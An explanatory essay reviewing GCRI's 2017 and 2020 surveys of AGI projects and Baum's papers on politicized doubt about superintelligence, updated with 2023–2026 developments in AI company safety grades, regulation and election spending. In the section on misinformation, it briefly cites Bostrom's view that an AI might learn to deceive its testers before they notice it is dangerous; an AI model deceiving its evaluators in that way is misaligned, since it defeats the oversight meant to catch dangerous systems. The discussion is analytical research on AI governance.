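GCRI has twice tried to list every effort to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching, and the field had hardly grown. Both lists put OpenAI and DeepMind among the largest projects but left out most work on deep learning, the technique behind the systems those two companies are now known for.

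Baum explained the survey's purpose in de Neufville's *November Newsletter* (2017). He thought researchers had written a lot about the risks of AGI but had rarely referred to the people trying to create it. Earlier surveys had covered the technical designs of selected projects. Baum wanted to include every project because someone drafting a treaty, for instance, needs to know which countries to include.

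### What counted as a project

For the 2017 survey, Baum worked from published sources, which GCRI's summary lists as 11 technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists and many web searches. For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and her co-authors added suggestions from readers of the first and searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They searched mainly in English, and neither survey could cover secret projects.

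The surveys used a broad definition that covered projects working toward AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, as well as computer simulations of the brain. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has used a much more demanding definition, under which AGI would automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

The project also had to be active, meaning it had published some update within a three-year window, 2018 to 2020 for the second survey. A paper, a blog post or a change to its website was enough. The update didn't have to show technical progress, because the real work might be going on in private. As a result, the list can include projects that have shut down. Uber had closed its AI laboratory by the time the researchers finished in 2020, but they still counted it as active that year.

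They set aside another 39 groups that used terms such as "AGI" but showed little sign of working on it. Some may have used the terms to attract attention. The researchers did not judge whether the 72 remaining projects had any chance of success. One of these is Nigel, a digital assistant that the Oregon company Kimera announced in 2016 as the first AGI ready for commercial use.

### The seven attributes

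The researchers recorded the same seven attributes for each project:

| Attribute | What they recorded | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | University, government, nonprofit, private company, public company or none | Each type calls for different rules |
| Open source | Whether AGI code was available to everyone, on request or not at all | Open code lets anyone, anywhere, work on AGI |
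| Military ties | Any funding from, or work with, a military | Countries might want AGI for military dominance |
| Nation | The lead country and any partner countries | It shows which governments could regulate the work |
| Stated goals | Benefiting humanity, advancing knowledge, profit and others | Projects with similar goals have less reason to race |
| Safety | How the project treated the dangers of AGI | Careless projects could cause a catastrophe |
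| Size | Five categories, from about 5 full-time staff or fewer to 50 or more | Larger projects may be more likely to succeed |

Several of these come from a theory about races. If whoever builds AGI first gains an enormous advantage, each project is tempted to save time by neglecting safety, although everyone would be better off if nobody did. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues analyzed such a race mathematically in 2016 and found that the danger increases when there are more projects, when each cares more about being the one that wins, and when their abilities are similar. Similar abilities matter because a project with a one-month lead, unlike one with a two-year lead, can't spend a year on safety and still finish first.

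The surveys measured the projects' size, although the theory concerns their ability. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that size is an imperfect and possibly misleading substitute. They used it because projects rarely publish the information needed to judge their ability, and because experts disagreed about which technical approaches would work.

The surveys took projects' stated goals at face value, so they counted a project as seeking profit only if it said so. Only three did, although 45 of the 72 projects were at least partly in companies. The figures for goals therefore show how projects presented themselves in public. The surveys acknowledge this and suggest interviews as a way to learn more.

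Under the code attribute, a project counted as open source if it had published any code related to its AGI work. OpenAI and DeepMind both qualified, but an outsider could not necessarily have used that code to rebuild their best systems.

### How they rated safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted projects into four categories:

- Active: the project has a dedicated effort to address AGI safety.
- Moderate: it acknowledges the issue but has no dedicated effort.
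- Dismissive: it argues that the concerns are wrong or misguided.
- Unspecified: the available sources don't settle the matter.

The researchers gave each project one rating, even in mixed cases. A project that worked on safety and also dismissed other people's concerns counted as active. One that acknowledged some dangers and dismissed others counted as moderate.

For example, the researchers recorded Susaro, a small AI firm run by Richard Loosemore, as a private company in the United States with a partner in the United Kingdom. Its GitHub page contained no code, and they could not determine whether it had military ties. On its website, the company promised to advance "human and planetary welfare", so they listed its goals as benefiting both humanity and the natural world.

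Susaro's website promised AI with so much built-in protection that becoming unfriendly would be "virtually impossible." But Loosemore had also written that a class of AGI doomsday scenarios was logically incoherent and that people could dismiss them as extremely implausible. Under the rule for mixed cases, Susaro counted as active on safety.

The rule is reasonable, because someone can work hard on safety while rejecting a particular account of the danger. But an active rating required very little evidence of work. Susaro got the same rating as OpenAI and DeepMind, which were researching long-term safety together. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, was rated active because its commercial partner advertised software that could explain its conclusions. Another company was rated active for describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Yet Mauhn,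 a Belgian company that advertised a focus on ethics and safety, was rated only moderate.

The researchers rated 18 of the 72 projects active on safety, 12 moderate and 4 dismissive, and found no position for the other 38. They took this as strong evidence that AGI developers widely neglected safety, though they noted that some might have been working on it privately. The neglect was probably real, but the lack of a stated position did not mean the same thing for every project. A psychology laboratory that models human memory may never have thought of its work as dangerous, whereas a company that promised AGI within five years had an obvious reason to address safety.

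### Why the count rose

The field grew by two projects between 2017 and 2020, although the surveys counted 45 projects in the first year and 72 in the second. Fitzgerald and colleagues used their new methods to recount the projects that had been active in 2017, and found 70 in 36 countries. By 2020, 13 of these had stopped and 57 had continued. Another 15 had started, which brought the total to 72.

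The second survey lists 39 projects that are not in the first, 24 of which were already active in 2017. The researchers found 26 of the 39 through new search methods: 14 from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. Without those methods, they would have listed 46 projects, with 33 surviving from the first survey and 13 new ones.

The table compares Baum's original list with the recount and the 2020 list. All the figures follow the 2020 coding rules, and a project can belong to two types of institution.

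| | 2017, original list | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Public companies | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Open-source code | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Military ties | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
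| Moderate on safety | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive of safety | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No known position on safety | 26 | 39 | 38 |

The number of private companies more than triples from the first column to the last. Better searching accounts for 21 of the 28 additional companies, and change between 2017 and 2020 accounts for the other seven. University projects fell from 21 to 15 between 2017 and 2020, which the authors attribute mainly to project leaders moving to other work or retiring.

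The recount could also miss projects, because those that closed before 2020 are harder to find. Of Baum's original 45 projects, 12 (27%) had stopped by 2020, compared with only one of the 25 he had missed. Some of those 25 were new in 2017, which may explain part of the difference, but start-ups and hobby projects are not usually so durable. It seems likely that other missed projects had closed and left too little evidence to be found. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this would be rare, since Crunchbase and GitHub tend to keep the pages of inactive projects.

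If the missed projects had stopped at the same rate as the listed ones, there would have been about 33 instead of 25, and the 2017 total would have been about 78. The 2020 figure has an offsetting error. The recount for 2017 includes six projects that were active that year but had no public presence until later, and nobody in 2020 could have found their equivalents. If there were also six of those, the 2020 total would be 78 too. These corrections are rough, but they support the 2020 survey's conclusion that the field had changed little.

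The projects that Baum missed were also mostly small. Of the 39 added in 2020, 37 were in the two smallest size categories and the other two were medium-sized. Baum had thus missed more than a third of the projects he was looking for, but apparently none of the large ones. The 2017 survey was therefore a good guide to where most of the work was being done, but a poor way to find an obscure group that might succeed by luck.

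### The field in 2020

The projects ranged from one-person hobbies to teams of more than 100 full-time staff. Only four were in the largest size category: OpenAI, DeepMind, and two brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

Of the 72 projects, 32 were based in the United States, five in China and four in the United Kingdom. Chinese institutions led or joined nine projects, and six of those also involved the United States. The survey presents this overlap as a sign of cooperation more than competition.

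Nine projects had military ties, two had none, and the researchers could not tell for the other 61. Most of the nine were American university groups with research money from agencies such as the Office of Naval Research. Cyc had worked on terrorism analysis under a $25 million contract, and a company connected with Soar, a project at the University of Michigan, advertised military applications. The two Chinese government projects had worked with a military medical academy. None of this work appeared to be aimed at winning a war with AGI, though such an attempt would probably be secret.

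GCRI's summary of the 2020 survey describes three clusters of projects:

- Companies that were active on safety and said they wanted to benefit humanity.
- University projects that were not active on safety and said they wanted to advance knowledge.
- Small private companies that were not active on safety and had various goals.

Corporate and academic projects tended to state different goals. Of the 45 projects at least partly in companies, 26 had a stated goal of benefiting humanity, while 12 of the 15 at least partly in universities had a stated goal of advancing knowledge.

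The survey's individual entries for 2020 do not support its claim that universities paid less attention to safety than companies did. Ten of the 45 corporate projects (22%) were active on safety, compared with five of the 15 university projects (33%). Including moderate projects, the figures are 44% for companies and 40% for universities. One of the five university projects, Leabra, may have been misclassified, since a note elsewhere in the survey says it should have been moderate, but reclassifying it would still leave universities at 27%.

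The contrast is much stronger among the largest projects. OpenAI and DeepMind were active on safety, while the researchers found no position on it for Blue Brain or the Human Brain Project. The first cluster fairly describes a few important companies, but not companies in general.

### The rule about deep learning

In deep learning, a computer learns from large amounts of data by adjusting the connections in an artificial neural network. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out any project that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless its stated goal was to build AGI. Baum made a similar choice in 2017, and it matters more than any other decision in the surveys.

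One reason was that experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Paul Christiano had argued in 2016 that it might, while others thought AGI would need different algorithms. The other was that there were far too many deep learning projects to study one by one, and including them all would have produced the unremarkable finding that many people worked on deep learning.

The rule selected groups by their stated ambitions, even when their research was similar. It included OpenAI and DeepMind, which openly sought AGI. It excluded Google Brain, another research group at Google, on the grounds that it focused on narrow AI, although several of its researchers had helped invent the transformer in 2017, the design on which most large language models are based. The survey team also searched Amazon, Apple, Alibaba and four other large technology companies for AGI projects and found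 none.

OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could perform many tasks it was not specifically trained to do, in June 2020, just as the researchers began to collect their data. Their entry on OpenAI covers its funding, goals and safety work but does not mention language models.

To their credit, Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that the landscape "would look substantially different" if AGI could come from deep learning, and they named this as an important question for future research. They could have reduced the problem at the time by including any deep learning group above a certain size, whatever it said about AGI. This would have added perhaps a few dozen groups, including Google Brain, rather than thousands.

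The rule would exclude fewer of the important developers today, because more of them talk openly about AGI, which only a small community did in 2017. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported that several leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had the stated goal of building AGI.

Even a perfect list of AGI projects would have gone out of date within a few years, because many of today's developers did not exist when GCRI did the surveys. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades the safety practices of leading AI companies. At least four of the nine companies on its 2026 list, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were founded after the 2020 survey. The list also includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all appear in the 2020 survey,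 Meta as Facebook.

### What held by late 2026

Some of the surveys' conclusions have held up. They correctly predicted that companies would be the main developers. They also suggested that policymakers might do best to concentrate on the largest projects. This was good advice with respect to OpenAI and DeepMind, but policymakers going by size alone would have given just as much attention to Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

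Baum's most useful idea in 2017 was probably what he called profit–R&D synergy, in which work toward AGI also makes money in the short term. He thought this would make regulation much harder, since companies would have more to lose from it. The 2020 survey found only hints of this synergy. The condition Baum worried about now exists, since companies earn large revenues from the same general-purpose models that they hope to develop into AGI.

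The 2020 survey found no large government project, and no government has openly become a leading developer since. The companies on FLI's list are the ones that policymakers discuss. Like the 2020 survey, the list is evidence only about public projects, because a secret military program might leave no trace where either organization searched.

They also expected governments to act mainly as regulators. This has held up fairly well, though regulation is still incomplete. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a 269-page bill in the US Congress that would require the most advanced developers to hire licensed auditors. The auditors would check whether a company was following its own safety framework and whether its measures were good enough to deal with catastrophic risks. Illinois has passed a law whose audits check only whether a company is following its framework. According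 to the article, the federal bill may not pass.

Politicians have become more willing to discuss AGI by name. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that the Obama White House had avoided the subject in a series of events on AI. In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and FLI held a forum in the US Capitol on what advanced AI, including AGI, might mean for national security (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk*, 2026).

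The finding about military ties has held up much less well. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, writes that FLI's reviewers found AI companies reversing their earlier bans on military use. They criticized Anthropic, which had the best overall grade, for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike that hit a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

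Under the 2020 rules, any identifiable work with a military counts as a connection, so Anthropic would certainly have one. This would not necessarily contradict the survey's broader claim that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, since a military can buy a company's product without doing that. The survey treated governments as either regulators or builders of AGI. It gave little attention to them as customers, a role that could weaken regulation if officials come to depend on the companies they are supposed to control.

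The geographical finding is now only partly right. FLI gives its three highest grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are all American or American-owned, so the United States still has authority over much of the most advanced work. But China now has important developers of its own, such as DeepSeek, and the joint projects of 2020 are weak evidence of how those companies will behave. An agreement among the United States and its allies would leave out more of the field than it would have in 2020.

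The authors were most hopeful about cooperation. They thought shared staff, joint projects and a loose agreement on benefiting humanity might help developers avoid a dangerous race. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), a report on the FLI grades, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These reversals are what the race theory predicts for companies with similar abilities and strong reasons to finish first. They don't prove competition caused the change, but they suggest that stated goals were a poor guide to how the companies would act under pressure.

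### What tracks developers now

GCRI does not appear to have published a third survey. The closest thing to a replacement is the FLI index, but GCRI tried to find and describe every project, while FLI has experts judge a few well-known companies.

FLI published its first index in 2024. It covered six companies, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum. Anthropic got a C, and no other company scored above a D+. The winter 2025 edition covered eight companies. FLI also sends companies a questionnaire, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time that winter. Their answers give FLI information that GCRI could not have found in the published sources it relied on.

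For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. The index breaks these areas into 37 indicators, such as how a company assesses risks and what it tells the public. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is 4.0. It notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

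The area closest to GCRI's rating is existential safety, which covers how companies plan to control AI at least as capable as humans. Two companies got a D+ in this area, one got a D and the other six failed.

The evidence behind these grades is much more detailed than a single word such as "active". For one indicator, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) notes that OpenAI had committed to pause development or deployment if its safeguards could not deal with the risks it identified, but had published no quantitative safety plan. FLI found regular updates to Google DeepMind's research and planning but no explicit strategy for keeping AGI under control.

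GCRI had rated both companies active in 2020. The two assessments don't conflict, because a company can have a safety team without a convincing plan. But someone who read only the 2020 survey might have taken "active" to mean "adequate", and FLI's reviewers clearly don't think the two are the same. Letter grades, however, depend heavily on the judgment of a few experts, and a C+ gives a false impression of precision. GCRI's categories were crude, but anyone could look up the evidence for a project and check whether the rating followed from the rules.

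Because FLI's method starts with companies that are already prominent, it would also miss an important new developer until that developer became well known. The GCRI surveys were designed to find little-known projects, and they found dozens using Crunchbase and GitHub.

A third survey could still do this job if it used a different rule for inclusion. A rule based on computing power or staff would identify the groups most able to build AGI, including those that avoid the term. Surveys would also have to be more frequent, since a company can now go from its founding to the front of the field in less than the three years between the first two.

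## Doubt about superintelligence as a political tool

Many of the AGI projects in GCRI's surveys belonged to companies, and companies have often played down the dangers of their products. Baum published two papers about this in the journal *Information* in 2018, both reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018) asked whether people might spread doubt about superintelligence for their own ends, such as avoiding regulation. In the companion paper, he proposed ways to keep false claims from spreading and to correct the ones that did.

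The idea came from the debate over climate change. In GCRI's *October Newsletter*, Baum wrote that highly profitable industries do much to drive the risks from both climate change and superintelligence, but that only the climate debate had received much study.

### Two kinds of skepticism

Baum calls skepticism intellectual if its purpose is to understand the subject better, and politicized if someone voices it in public to achieve something else. The same sentence can be either. "We can't be sure this chemical is dangerous" might be a toxicologist's honest summary or a lobbyist's argument for delaying a ban.

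Purposes are often mixed. Peter Bentley, an AI researcher, argued in 2018 that claims about superintelligence attract investment and regulation, and that AI then fails to live up to them, causing another "AI winter", a period in which interest and funding collapse. He urged readers to marvel at the specialists who build AI instead of fearing it. The worry has a basis in history. In 1973, a critical report led the British Science Research Council to slash its support for AI. But Bentley was also defending his own profession. He may have believed what he wrote because of the evidence, because another winter would hurt his field, or for both reasons, and he may not have known which mattered more.

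Baum thinks such mixtures are common and don't destroy the value of an argument. He also accepts that politicized doubt can be sincere, and quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Such a person's fault is reaching the conclusion before doing the analysis, which is much harder for an outsider to detect than a lie.

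### The tobacco strategy

The American tobacco industry showed how to use doubt to protect a profitable product. By the early 1950s there was substantial evidence that smoking caused cancer, though it was less conclusive than it is today. In 1954 the industry set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which promoted scientists whose views were useful to the industry. Its head was C. C. Little, a respected geneticist who blamed cancer on genetic weakness.

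The tobacco industry only had to make the safety of cigarettes look like an open question, because journalists would then report two sides and governments would have a reason to wait. This worked for decades. The US government sued nine tobacco companies and two trade organizations in 1999 for conspiring to deceive the public. It won in 2006, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009.

Writers call this the tobacco strategy, and Baum describes how other industries adopted it. Fossil fuel interests questioned the science of acid rain and then of global warming. A 2017 study found that ExxonMobil expressed much more doubt about climate change in its newspaper advertisements than in its internal documents and peer-reviewed papers. Chemical makers and other businesses disputed research on substances that harm the nervous system. According to Philippe Grandjean, who studies mercury in seafood,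 the tuna industry spent $25 million on advertisements criticizing his work and that of other scientists, more than he had ever received in grants for mercury research.

Ideology can be a motive as well as profit. Baum cites a study which found that more than 90% of books skeptical of environmental problems had links to conservative think tanks. Some of the people involved opposed regulation on principle, and one feared that a UN environmental summit was a socialist plot.

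The strategy works partly because reporters try to cover both sides of a question and scientists tend to stress what they don't know. In some areas of policy, regulators must also show strong evidence of harm before they can act, so any remaining uncertainty favors the company. Baum argues that this standard is unsuitable for superintelligence, because by the time anyone had proved it catastrophic, it could be too late to act.

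### Early signs in 2018

Baum found hints that doubt about superintelligence was already serving political ends. He thought the most significant came from academics like Bentley who wanted to protect their field's reputation and funding. He expected this motive to be weaker than usual in 2018, because AI was booming and researchers had little reason to worry about their jobs.

His second example was the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written that as far as he knew there were "no projects to build an AGI". GCRI's 2017 survey had found 45, including one at Harvard, where Pinker taught. Baum suspected Pinker was fitting AI into a larger story about human progress, but acknowledged that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. Pinker's error is not evidence of a political purpose.

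The third group was company leaders. Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had expressed doubts about superintelligence. One observer suggested that Zuckerberg wanted people to think of software as friendly, since the idea that computers are inherently risky could damage his business. Baum admitted that this might be conjecture.

He concluded that there was far less politicized skepticism about superintelligence than about tobacco or climate change. Skeptics weren't running advertising campaigns and rarely attacked the scholars they disagreed with. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but later apologized. Only two of the 45 AGI projects dismissed concerns about the technology's dangers.

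Baum expected this to change if AGI became profitable and governments threatened to regulate it. He cited a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, who mostly held liberal views but tended to oppose regulation. He predicted that companies would mainly question whether superintelligence was dangerous, while academics might be more inclined to question whether it was possible.

### Why it could work unusually well

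Baum gave four reasons to think that politicized doubt about superintelligence would be even more effective than the earlier campaigns:

- Many of the relevant experts build the technology. He compared this to a world in which the agronomists who grow tobacco were the ones who studied whether it caused cancer.
- Doubt has deep roots in computer science because of the AI winters. Companies could therefore quote skeptics who had never taken their money, and who would be more convincing for that reason.
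- The uncertainty is hard to resolve. Climate science rests on fairly simple physics, and a laboratory can demonstrate how greenhouse gases trap heat. No comparable theory predicts how a superintelligence would behave, and testing one could itself be catastrophic.
- Some of the companies control what people read. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu could shape public opinion in ways that a cigarette maker could not.

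The first and third reasons support each other, because the public has to rely more on the people who know the technology best when outsiders cannot run a decisive test. But the first reason assumes that these experts will mostly want to avoid restrictions. If they came to fear what they were building, their expertise would make their warnings more persuasive.

### Remedies

Baum wanted people who debate superintelligence to know about the tobacco strategy, so that honest skeptics could turn down invitations from groups that would misuse their remarks. He also wanted researchers to work toward a scientific consensus and publicize it, and he recommended talking to AI companies early, before they settled on a policy.

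The companion paper deals with misinformation in general. It emphasizes prevention, because people find it hard to forget a false claim. In one kind of experiment, people heard that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction, but still named the chemicals when asked to explain the fire. GCRI's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* lists five ways to prevent misinformation and four ways to correct it:

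| Strategy | Purpose | Example or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Educate prominent people | Prevent | Teach AI researchers from other specialties about superintelligence, as climate scientists have taught TV weather forecasters about climate |
| Make false claims costly | Prevent | Warn speakers that fact-checkers are watching |
| Mobilize against institutions that mislead | Prevent | Employees can protest, as Google's did over a military project |
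| Point the media to real disputes | Prevent | Debate how to regulate AGI, not whether anyone is trying to build it |
| Use the law | Prevent | Sue, as the US government did in the tobacco case |
| Build expert consensus | Correct | Start with easy points, such as the existence of AGI projects |
| Address people's motives | Correct | Acknowledge the value of AI research before discussing its dangers |
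| Warn people in advance | Correct | Explain a false claim, and who gains from it, before they hear it |
| Explain the error in detail | Correct | Use long explanations in classrooms and journals, where people have time for them |

An experiment with American state legislators supports the second strategy. Researchers sent a random group of them letters about the damage a bad rating from a fact-checker could do, and those legislators then made fewer false statements. Baum doubted that the law would help much, because the tobacco case took ten years and came after decades of deception, and AI could change completely in that time.

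The main weakness of the companion paper is its definition of misinformation, which includes claims that nobody yet knows to be false. Baum's example is a disagreement between Bostrom and the AGI developer Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks an AI might learn to deceive its testers before they notice that it is dangerous, while Goertzel thinks they would notice first. Baum writes that only one of them can be right about any given system, so the other view is misinformation. By that definition, almost every serious researcher spreads misinformation. Baum does say that open questions need research and more careful handling, but a strategy like damaging people's reputations is fair only when the claim is clearly false. That strategy suits Pinker's statement about AGI projects, but it would be harmful if people used it against Bostrom or Goertzel.

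### Alarm from the companies, 2023 to 2026

The first major test went against Baum's expectations. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Tobacco executives never made a similar statement about cigarettes while their industry was fighting regulation.

People who work on AI have also raised the alarm. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that received 173 million views on Twitter, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). More than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had already endorsed finding ways to control the pace of development, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, came to support this too. Baum was half right about experts. They did have unusual influence over the debate,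 but many of them used it to warn people.

Parts of the industry still fought regulation. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and the following year he signed a milder law, SB 53. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reports that many of the industry's political donors despise Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills.

### The money in the 2026 elections

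In August 2025, some of these donors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise unlimited money to support or oppose candidates as long as they work independently of the candidates' campaigns. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the network had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. This is five times what the tuna industry reportedly spent on its campaign.

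The network's purpose has a lot in common with the tobacco strategy. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes a Washington Post article saying the network's goal was "to quash a philosophical debate" about the risk of AI overpowering humanity. That is the newspaper's description, though, and the industry's public arguments are mostly about other issues. The Next Web (2026) reports that companies want a single national framework because they think 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China. Someone could accept that argument and still believe that superintelligence is extremely dangerous.

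The advertisements fit Baum's forecast even less, because many don't mention AI. Koltai found that Leading the Future's money had paid for one ad praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Republican a "MAGA warrior". The tobacco industry tried to change what people believed about cigarettes, while these ads are meant only to elect particular candidates, whatever voters think about AI.

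Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, argues in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on regulation. She argues that a major purpose of the spending is to send a message to other candidates.

The other side had money too, which makes the contest very different from Grandjean's. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit related to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic prohibited the use of its money on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent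 more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future did no better in the general election. It spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost, so party probably mattered more than AI money. By late October, according to Sledge, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

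Baum had predicted that the industry would be able to spend as much as tobacco or fossil fuel companies, and the donations support that prediction. They give less support to his view that its campaigns would be unusually effective. He was thinking of a public that would be unsure whom to believe, but by 2026 many voters distrusted the industry and disliked its data centers. Money could still buy influence in less visible ways. Leading the Future spent most of its general election budget on safe seats, where the candidates it supported were likely to enter Congress.

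### The campaign against the warnings

The strongest evidence of politicized doubt comes from the weeks after Coxon's resignation. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and sort them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI. Some tweets called effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety, a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left" or argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack increased sharply after the resignation. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and other political groups.

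This resembles the personal attacks on researchers that Baum found in the disputes over mercury and climate change but hardly at all in the AI debate of 2018. But Johnston sympathizes with the safety advocates, and he searched for accounts making these attacks, so his sample cannot show how common the attacks were among skeptics. A sudden increase would also be expected after such a widely discussed resignation, even without coordination. He found that critics with no known ties to the industry also posted heavily, including a few on the left who thought the companies were exaggerating the danger to promote themselves.

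President Trump also dismissed the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world, writing "I am the Hoax Buster" in a September 14 post. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared such fears to warnings about climate change. He called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that he promised a week later to speed up work on "super intelligence".

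Trump evidently thinks superintelligence is possible and doubts only that it is dangerous. Baum had expected this kind of doubt from companies, because it lets them keep promoting the benefits. The president may believe what he says, but he used it to argue against regulation, and by Baum's definition even sincere doubt can be politicized.

### The opposite charge

Other critics think the companies' alarm is the real political tool. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of extinction makes AI developers look like humanity's indispensable guardians and helps them raise enormous sums. He says it also draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant automated surveillance. He points out that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often racing to build it.

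Baum anticipated part of this in 2018, when he wrote that AI companies might express concern about superintelligence to seem responsible and avoid regulation. He compared this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates what it does for the environment. For example, an oil company might advertise the solar panels on its headquarters while most of its business makes climate change worse. Baum saw one advantage in such an advertisement, which may mislead people about the company but still conveys that climate change is real and matters.

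A company could exaggerate its own caution and still be right about the danger. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros* (2026) takes roughly this position. The digital rights group says the public can't trust the industry to regulate itself but should believe that its technology is dangerous, and it calls for strict regulation.

O'Sullivan's explanation is plausible for fundraising but fits less well with some of the regulation he describes. He notes that a US executive order on AI placed its toughest obligations on developers of the most powerful models. If those developers raised the alarm to escape regulation, the alarm had the opposite effect. He could reply that large companies can afford such obligations more easily than smaller rivals can, and would prefer them to stricter rules on labor or surveillance. That is possible, but the reasoning has the same gap as Baum's argument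 about Pinker, because a company can benefit from a warning that it gave for other reasons.

A better test is whether a company supports rules that would restrict it. Anthropic's donations are some evidence of sincerity, because the nonprofit it funds opposes federal attempts to freeze state regulation without adequate federal safeguards (WYSU, 2026). But Anthropic might expect such rules to hurt its competitors more. The evidence on OpenAI is mixed, because Altman supports controlling the pace of development while Brockman is among the largest donors to a network that wants light regulation. Both companies have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, which is a reason to give binding rules more weight than expressions of concern.

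### Honest doubters

Anyone who believes in the risk can misuse the concept of politicized skepticism to dismiss a skeptic without answering the argument. They can say that a skeptic at a company is protecting profits, that one at a university is protecting grants, and that one with no connection to AI is promoting a worldview. Since nearly everyone has some interest in the outcome, the label could fit almost any critic.

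It could apply equally well to the other side. Baum notes in the companion paper that some people may believe in superintelligence because building it is their life's ambition, or because they care deeply about extreme catastrophes. The second description applies to GCRI, which would have less reason to study AI if the risk turned out to be small.

Baum says he takes no side on whether the skeptics are right. Superintelligence might never exist, or might not be dangerous. Even if it is a major risk, he writes, regulation could do more harm than good, and then politicized skepticism might be useful. He does assume the subject deserves some attention now.

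Baum's examples are less neutral than this, because the danger was real in the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical campaigns. A reader who then turns to AI will probably expect the skeptics to be wrong again. He regards the history as a reason to expect harm from politicized doubt, but the sample is biased because historians have more reason to study industries that denied a real danger than those that correctly rejected a false alarm.

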